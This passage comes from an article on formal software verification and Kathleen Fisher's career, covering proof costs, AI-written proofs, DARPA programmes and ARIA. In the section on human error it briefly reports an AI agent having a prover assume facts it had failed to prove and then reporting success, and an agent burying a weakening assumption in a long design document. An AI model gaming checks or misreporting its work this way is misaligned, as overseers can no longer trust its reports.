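| CompCert compiler | 6,000, plus 4,000 defining its languages | 32,000 | about 5 | 3 | its output runs 12% slower than that of GCC at a common setting |
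| CertiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 | 18,500 | about 9 | 1 | less than 2 times slower on most tests |
| RockSalt sandbox checker | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | under 2 | faster than Google's checker |

Of seL4's 13 person-years, two went into designing and writing the kernel and 11 into proving it correct. The team spent another nine on its proof tools. The speed test measures how quickly one program can send a message to another, which matters most for a microkernel, and seL4 was about 10 per cent slower. Donaldson quotes an earlier count of about 200,000 lines for the whole seL4 development. The larger figure probably includes security proofs that the team added later.

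Fisher and colleagues call seL4 "something of an outlier" and say that other systems needed less proof for their size. By their own figures, this is not true of RockSalt, which needed about twice as much proof per line as seL4, but RockSalt has only 100 lines of code and is a poor guide to larger systems. They explain more convincingly why seL4 needed more proof per line than CompCert. A kernel is harder to specify, and its parts depend heavily on one another, whereas CompCert translates a program in more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof.

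The authors concede that the effort required was a serious obstacle and that experts were scarce. A 2006 study had estimated that there were fewer than 5,000 in the world. The vocabulary could also put people off, so one Amazon engineer taught model checking to his colleagues as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". Verified programs tended to be slower, because programmers usually gain speed by adding special cases, and each special case needs more proof. Verification also takes time, which matters in competitive markets. Full proofs would probably always cost too much for web entertainment, they write, unless regulators, insurers or courts demanded them.

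They reply that the cost of a proof should be compared with the cost of the flaws it prevents, though they admit that the cost of flaws is hard to calculate, especially for attacks. Software companies have rarely had to pay for damage from their bugs, so a proof that would benefit society might still be a poor investment for the company that pays for it.

### Wrong specifications, faulty hardware and human error

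A proof is worth little if the specification is wrong, but Chlipala (2018) argues in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* that even a modest specification excludes the most common attacks. One could prove that a route-finding program returns the shortest route, or only that every place it returns is on the map. Either proof would rule out a buffer overflow that lets an attacker run arbitrary code, because the attacker could then make the program return anything.

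This reply is good for memory errors but weak for mistakes of logic. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp 2026), AI agents wrote security software and proved it free of errors such as overflows. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two inputs in the formula that produces encryption keys. Every proof succeeded and the opening exchange of messages worked, but the first encrypted packet failed when Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. Nobody had specified the order of the inputs, so no proof covered it. Fisher and colleagues accept the general point when they warn that a guarantee "may be weaker than needed".

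Hardware is another weak point. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in 2018, used the timing of ordinary processor operations to extract secrets from programs that were working as written. HACMS assumed correct hardware, and Fisher and colleagues list accurate processor models as unfinished research. Chlipala's answer is to include timing in the specification and prove theorems about hardware and software together. An error in the description of the processor should then make the combined proof fail.

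The xv6 work partly supports his view. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official model of the RISC-V processor when they could not complete a proof about memory. But they still had to assume that real chips follow the model, and their theorem does not rule out one program learning another's secrets. Philipp tested for timing leaks because his proofs could not detect them.

Formal methods also leave room for human error. People make mistakes in long proofs, but a proof assistant's checker is small and rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. The checker can't stop an operator from choosing a weak password, a problem that Fisher and colleagues leave outside their argument. It also doesn't test whether a theorem is worth having. Philipp's agent once had the prover assume the facts it had failed to prove, then reported success. One of the xv6 theorems was meant to show that files survive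 a crash, but it assumed that the computer restarted each time with a new disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and found out only when they asked whether all the work was finished.

### What proofs cost now

AI systems have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that in 2020 a specialised system called Proverbot9001 could prove 19.4 per cent of 501 theorems taken from CompCert. The paper's method is to give whole theorems to an ordinary coding agent.

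The xv6 project is the closest recent match for seL4. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and its proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for every line of code, five times seL4's ratio. Kaashoek and Zeldovich finished in 102 days and spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus cloud computer rental. Even if both men worked every day, that is about seven person-months, roughly a twentieth of the 11 person-years that seL4's proof took. The length of a proof is therefore no longer a useful measure of the work or money it requires, since machines write and check it.

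The two kernels differ in what has been proved about them. The xv6 proof covers several processors running at once and a file system that survives power cuts, which seL4's does not. But seL4's researchers proved limits on the flow of information between programs, and the xv6 theorem doesn't even guarantee that the system will respond. A fairer comparison may be with FSCQ, a verified file system that Kaashoek and Zeldovich built with others by 2015. Fisher and colleagues put the effort for that file system alone at just under five person-years.

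Other projects report similar time savings. Philipp supervised agents for about six hours to produce a verified implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable one. He estimates an overall time saving of 20 to 40 times, but he bases this on that one comparison, and the proof shows only that the program has no run-time errors. According to Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used AI to verify a safety checker for the programming language Move in 27 working days, instead of an estimated five to six months without it.

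Proofs that take less effort also weaken one of the oldest objections to verification. In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that real programs keep changing, and that a changed program might be as hard to verify as a new one. Donaldson supports them with the example of seL4, where adding one feature to the kernel took about a person-year of re-verification. Fisher and colleagues replied in 2017 that a proof assistant can replay an old proof and show where it breaks, though an expert still had to repair it. For xv6, agents did the repairs. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the specification had changed as well as the code.

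Changing specifications was the slowest part of the project. The researchers wrote about 160,000 words of instructions, and when they had not fully understood a problem, agents could spend days producing theorems that did not help. Both researchers were already experts in verified operating systems. Donaldson, whose current project has ARIA funding, expects that with AI, many more people will know enough to use formal methods, but fewer will understand them deeply.

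## Her later roles and the push for adoption, 2021 to 2026

### Back at DARPA

Fisher returned to DARPA in October 2021 as deputy director of the Information Innovation Office (I2O), which runs the agency's computing, AI and cybersecurity programs. She became its director in May 2022. Having managed individual programs on her first tour, she now led the program managers. ARIA puts her portfolio at $500 million, with more than 50 programs and more than 20 program managers.

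By then formal methods had spread well beyond HACMS. DARPA's *Hackable code and the formal fix* (2024) lists eight current programs that use them. One, PROVERS, develops tools that help engineers without special training to design software that is easy to verify and to repair the proofs when the code changes. Another, V-SPELLS, develops tools for modernising large, old software.

Accounts of her post in 2025 conflict. In June 2025, Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* called her I2O's deputy director, while Daigle (2025), reporting on the same event in *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques*, called her the director. Her official DARPA biography, *Kathleen Fisher*, shows that she had given up the deputy title in 2022. By December 2025 she had moved to RAND, so she left DARPA in the second half of that year. She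 said that December that she had been director for four years, which is right only if she was counting her time as deputy.

### From "this can work" to "we are choosing not to"

After HACMS, Fisher argued that formal methods could protect real systems. As head of I2O, she said that people already knew how to build much safer software but had decided not to. In Darktrace's *A world where software vulnerabilities are the exception*, she said that the industry suffered from "learned helplessness", a belief that software will always be vulnerable and that people can only wait for the next attack.

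Fisher argued most forcefully for adoption in June 2025, when DARPA invited more than 300 people from the military, industry and universities to a meeting on formal methods. She said most organisations have left their doors and windows open, and that they know how to close and lock them but are "choosing not to use that technology". She called the tools "ready for prime time". She also told Breaking Defense that formal methods are "not going to solve all problems", and that a well-resourced adversary could probably still break in, but it would be harder and take longer.

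In *The Great Security Update*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution that December, she added that nobody should want perfect security. If no one could break into a house, an owner who lost the keys would have to buy a new house. Asked how long it would take to fix decades of bad software, she said it depended more on motivation than on technology. Her example was the year 2000 problem, when programs that stored years as two digits were about to fail and society organised itself to repair them in time.

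HACMS showed that leading researchers with DARPA funding could secure a few vehicles, and that Boeing's engineers could apply the results with some help. It does not establish the stronger claim that the rest of the defence industry is choosing insecurity. That claim depends on ordinary contractors being able to use the tools now, at a price they or their customers would accept.

### What holds contractors back

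DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* calls formal methods tools affordable and usable by ordinary engineers. It also lists drawbacks: some tools require a high level of expertise, training takes time, and the tools are less polished than conventional ones and need more investment at the start. DARPA expects later savings to make up for this.

Engineers at the defence company BAE Systems tried the tools as part of PROVERS. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*, describe a safety-critical system with a large C++ codebase and skilled developers who had no training in proof. They had little interest in learning a new specification language, which ruled out proof assistants such as Coq from the start. Model checkers were of limited use because few models of the system existed, and the team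 found no tool to generate them from C++.

The team then looked at tools in which programmers annotate the code with what each function requires and guarantees. Verifying a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9 took seven lines of annotation. Most of these were needed to prove that the loop would end, which is obvious even to a novice. A deeper problem was that nobody had written down what the individual functions were supposed to do.

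Static analysers needed no annotations, but together produced more than 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 in libraries the system used. The team also ran them on a small file with several known bugs. IKOS gave 17 warnings but missed a memory leak that another analyser caught. Infer, the Facebook analyser that Fisher and her co-authors had classed as sound in 2017, reported no bugs.

This is one company's experience with free tools, and Fisher had long advised against verifying old code. A cyber-retrofit, which isolates such code, would avoid many of these difficulties. But the BAE team is the kind of user she has in mind, and its engineers lacked a ready-made solution rather than refusing to use one.

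The evidence about incentives supports Fisher's argument better. Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, told Congress that software developers had for decades been "insulated from responsibility for defects in their products", as Darktrace reports. Byron Cook, the Amazon vice president who joined Fisher in the December interview, recalled a company that had kept its device drivers outside the operating system's kernel, where they could do less damage. The company gave up that protection and moved them into the kernel because some games ran too slowly.

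Amazon, by contrast, has reasons to use formal methods. Customers with sensitive data ask it hard questions about security, and it can spread the cost of one proof over all its customers. Cook said that Amazon's cloud business has proved the correctness of a program that runs more than a billion times a second to decide whether to allow customer requests. But he also said that a team working on a verified hypervisor had roughly one formal-methods expert for every engineer, and that some Amazon teams reasonably do without proofs because they face different threats.

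Defence contractors answer to a single large customer, the Pentagon, which has not settled what to ask for. In *Provable Security*, Shull (2026), who directs the Pentagon's work on advanced computing and software, sets out its thinking as of May 2026. The obstacles he lists are too few experts, the difficulty of fitting the tools into normal development and the lack of policies that reward their use. He lists high cost as a misconception, but the first part of his department's draft strategy is to find out what the methods cost and what they deliver, so the evidence for calling it a misconception is still incomplete.

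Shull asked his audience how the government should describe the requirements for a security upgrade, monitor the work and know whether it had succeeded. His tentative answer is a ladder of five things that a contract could demand:

1. A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically from the software.
2. A description of every valid input at every interface.
3. A certificate of memory safety.
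4. Models of the system, with proofs of stated properties.
5. A full specification of correct behaviour, with proofs of security against a defined threat model.

He sums up the second step as "Lock the front door, and all doors", much as Fisher would. A program could begin with the cheaper steps and take the later ones only if its risks justified them. If Fisher is right that people choose not to use formal methods, under this approach the choice belongs more to the Pentagon, which writes the contracts, than to the engineers who carry them out.

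### Orders, pilots and tests

In her short account of HACMS, Fisher says the program's success led to a clause naming it in the John McCain defense act of 2018. The clause required the Defense Department to study programming languages and tools of that kind, but did not require anyone to use them. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its report on the 2026 defense act, ordering a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods research into production. In May 2026 Shull was still presenting that strategy as "pre-decisional" and asking what it lacked.

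Meanwhile, Fisher's office set up trials on working military systems. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a set of projects, each lasting about 24 months and funded jointly by DARPA and a military service. The projects are meant to produce a guide for other programs and to measure how much security the tools add and how much money, time and expertise they take, which are figures Shull's strategy needs.

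The first system is the MQ-9 Reaper, a large Air Force drone made by General Atomics. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) explains that testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. DARPA hopes to shorten this with tools that build models from existing source code, so that engineers can find problems before the formal tests begin. The Air Force chose the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles there. That makes the Reaper a sensible place to start, but success on it would be weaker evidence that the tools would work on more difficult systems.

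In June 2025 Fisher expected the Army, the Navy and NASA, standing in for the Space Force, to begin their own projects within a month or two. In September *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reported that the Army was still considering what its project should cover, and might include a whole line of equipment instead of one vehicle.

Fisher also announced an accelerator for smaller projects, which pays the makers of formal tools to work with defence companies. As she explained in MilitarySpot's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With DOD Cybersecurity*, a red team attacks the existing system, the company carries out a cyber-retrofit, and a red team attacks again. The company then writes up what it did in a standard format. The accelerator should show what a retrofit costs when an ordinary company carries it out, which HACMS could not. But like HACMS, it has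 no comparison system to separate the effect of the proofs from that of other factors.

Neither effort could have finished by late 2026. The accelerator accepted proposals until 5 November 2025 and its projects last 18 months, so the earliest could end in May 2027. A 24-month project on the Reaper would end in June 2027 if it began when it was announced, and Shull's timetable for all the capstones runs to 2028. DARPA does not appear to have published results from either effort or named the companies in the accelerator.

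In 2024 the Army completed a test that used formal methods to protect an MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. The test was part of Assured Micropatching, a DARPA program to repair software whose source code no longer exists. According to Mills and colleagues, attackers who got into the vehicle's systems still could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. Two of the three are officers assigned to DARPA and the third advises its director's office, so they have reason to promote the result, but they describe this and similar successes as small, scattered and largely unused by the services. They also repeat a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could remove 80 to 90 per cent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, without explaining how DARPA arrived at it.

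Shull counts more than 20 cases in which DARPA's tools moved into acquisition programs, through which the military buys its equipment. He also cites a 2025 Pentagon assessment of one product that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. He does not name the programs or the product, and a tool can enter an acquisition program long before any software built with it reaches the field, so the public evidence for military use still comes mainly from tests.

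### The AI Cyber Challenge

Even if formal methods were widely adopted, a great deal of unverified code would keep running for years. I2O's AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA launched in 2023, addressed that code by offering $29.5 million in prizes to teams that could build software to find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Fisher told Darktrace that traditional techniques could not deal with a problem of this size, and that finding flaws was of little use without a way to fix them.

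The organisers gave every team the same versions of open-source projects on which infrastructure depends, with vulnerabilities for the teams' systems to find and patch. Nearly 40 teams competed in the semi-final at DEF CON in August 2024. The stage was built as a model city to show what an attack on its utilities could do. Seven teams reached the final, and each received $2 million to develop its system further.

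Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the final in August 2025 and the first prize of $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori came second and third. Together, the finalists' systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws.

Fisher sees patching individual flaws as a complement to proving memory safety, which rules out all memory-safety flaws. In the December interview she cited the challenge as evidence that AI can find and fix bugs "at speed and scale", and argued that AI could also rewrite old code to a much higher standard. She would keep the bug finders running as a second line of defence. If society committed to fixing software, she said, these tools would seldom find anything, and most remaining vulnerabilities would come from hardware and people.

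DARPA has already begun rewriting code through a program called TRACTOR, which aims to translate C automatically into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. Cook pointed out that proofs are easier here than usual because the old program can serve as the specification for the new one. But a faithful translation also preserves the old program's logic errors.

### What AI and proofs can do for each other

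Fisher thinks AI has made better software more urgent. It helps attackers at every skill level, she said in the interview, and some of the best reverse engineers she knows are shocked by how much it can do alone. AI could also help defenders, and more than it helps attackers, if it made proofs much easier to produce.

Explaining her reasoning to ARIA in May 2026, she said that AI is very flexible but can do "something very stupid or untrustworthy", while formal methods are extremely trustworthy but very hard to work with. A language model can do the hard work of writing a proof, and nobody has to trust the model, because the proof checker determines whether the proof is valid.

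Cook explained that solvers can handle code without loops almost automatically. For a loop, someone has to supply an invariant, a statement that holds in every round, like the one about i and n in the 64-byte buffer proof. To prove that the loop ends, someone also has to find a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as n − i, which falls by 1 in each round. Programs that run several tasks at once need further statements about what each task may assume about the others. Finding all of these used to take a specialist, but Cook said language models are now good at it. Ordinary solvers can then check what the models suggest.

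The same annotations frustrated the engineers at BAE, so AI could remove one of the obstacles their report describes. AI helps less with the missing requirements. Cook called deciding what to prove by far the hardest part, and gave the rule "all data at rest is encrypted" as an example. Before anyone can prove it, people have to agree on which methods count as encryption, and on whether data that circulates endlessly through a network is ever at rest.

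Amazon sells a product that uses AI for this step too. A language model translates a written policy, such as a company's rules on family leave, into logic. The product then shows the customer how the rules would apply in awkward cases so that the customer can correct them. When someone later asks a question, the model translates it several times and a theorem prover checks that the translations agree. Cook said that this is why Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99 per cent, not 100. A misreading that appeared in every translation would pass the check. Fisher asked which rules should allow some room for judgement and who should exercise it.

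Collins Aerospace (2026), which leads one of the PROVERS teams, uses language models in a way that resembles Fisher's early work on PADS. Its engineers have a model write both a description of a data format and the code that reads the data, because people can check the description more easily than the code. PADS was based on the same idea, but a person wrote the description.

Fisher said models have few examples of formal proofs to learn from, but a proof checker can confirm that newly generated examples are correct, so developers could produce as many as they need. She also called for a benchmark that scores models on the security of the code they write, so that the leading companies would compete to produce good code as well as more of it. She argued that if models are going to write most software, there is no reason for them to write the unsafe kind. The benchmark is the most practical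 of her proposals for changing incentives, because only a handful of companies need to care about the score.

### RAND and ARIA

Fisher gave that interview as director of RAND's cybersecurity initiative, a post she held only briefly. In February 2026 she became chief executive of ARIA, which had chosen her from 314 applicants. By then the agency had launched nine programmes and committed more than £400 million.

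She has brought her concern with adoption to her new job at ARIA. Every ARIA programme is temporary, and she told the agency that the question is who takes over the work when it leaves. She now asks each programme director for an "impact maximisation plan" that sets out how the research will reach people who can use it. No one has described such a plan for HACMS, and its former manager was still looking for customers more than a decade after the programme began.

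Her years at a military agency raised concern that ARIA would move towards defence research. ARIA's announcement of her appointment did little to ease that concern, as it opened with an account of hackers attacking a military helicopter, but it also stated that the agency's mission was unchanged. Fisher herself says that DARPA's mission was national security, while ARIA's is to improve life in Britain and the world through science and technology. Neither her interview in May nor the announcement mentions any plan for military research.

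The ARIA programme closest to her own work is Safeguarded AI, which began in 2024, before she arrived. Its original plan was for an AI system to deliver each solution with a proof that the solution meets a safety specification, judged against a mathematical model of the world where it will operate. A simple checker could then accept or reject the proof. Fisher and Cook described the same idea for software, but a model of a power grid or a factory is much harder to get right than a model of a processor.

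Safeguarded AI turned towards cybersecurity in 2026, which brought it even closer to Fisher's field. ARIA's programme directors lead its programmes, so the change was not necessarily her doing. In May she named Safeguarded AI among the programmes she had enjoyed learning about, and she claimed no part in shaping it.
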